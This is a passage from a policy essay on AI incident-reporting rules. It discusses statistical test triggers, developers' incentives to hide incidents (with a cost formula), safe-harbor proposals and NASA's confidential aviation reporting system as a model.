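A model with a true success rate of 30 percent would fail to set off the trigger in 43 percent of tests. If the developer could run the test three times and submit the lowest score, that figure would rise to 82 percent without anyone faking a result. The rule would therefore have to require developers to report every test, including any they called practice. Lowering the trigger to 6 successful runs would catch more dangerous models, but a model with a true success rate of 20 percent would then set it off more often than not, and officials who receive mostly false alarms stop reading them.

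Fixed triggers also miss whatever nobody thought to list. No drafter would have included "files visa applications", for example. Drafters can reduce this problem by adding a general duty to report anything comparably serious, but then someone has to judge what counts as serious, which the trigger was meant to avoid.

Liability gives companies a reason not to report at all. Let R be what a report would cost a developer in lawsuits and lost business, d the chance that someone discovers the incident anyway, and F the extra penalty for having hidden it. A company that cares only about money reports when

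R < d(R + F), which gives R < dF/(1 − d)

With California's maximum fine of $1 million and a 10 percent chance of discovery, a company that considered only money would report only incidents that cost it less than about $111,000. The limit rises to $1 million at a 50 percent chance and $9 million at 90 percent. Tamper-resistant logs and outside investigators both raise the chance of discovery, so they can increase reporting more than a moderately larger fine would. Real companies also care about their reputation and sometimes about doing right, so many will report more.

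The other way to get more reports is to reduce R. GovAI recommends testing "safe harbor" arrangements that protect developers who report early and candidly, alongside mandatory reporting of near misses and independent investigation of serious ones. But a company could use a safe harbor to escape responsibility for a reckless act by reporting it.

Since the 1970s, American pilots who break a rule have been able to report it confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty if they report within ten days. Accidents, crimes and deliberate violations are not protected. A similar system for AI would be harder to keep confidential, because there are so few frontier developers that a report could identify the company even with its name removed. The system could still bar regulators from using a promptly filed report as evidence, while letting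 anyone harmed by the model sue.
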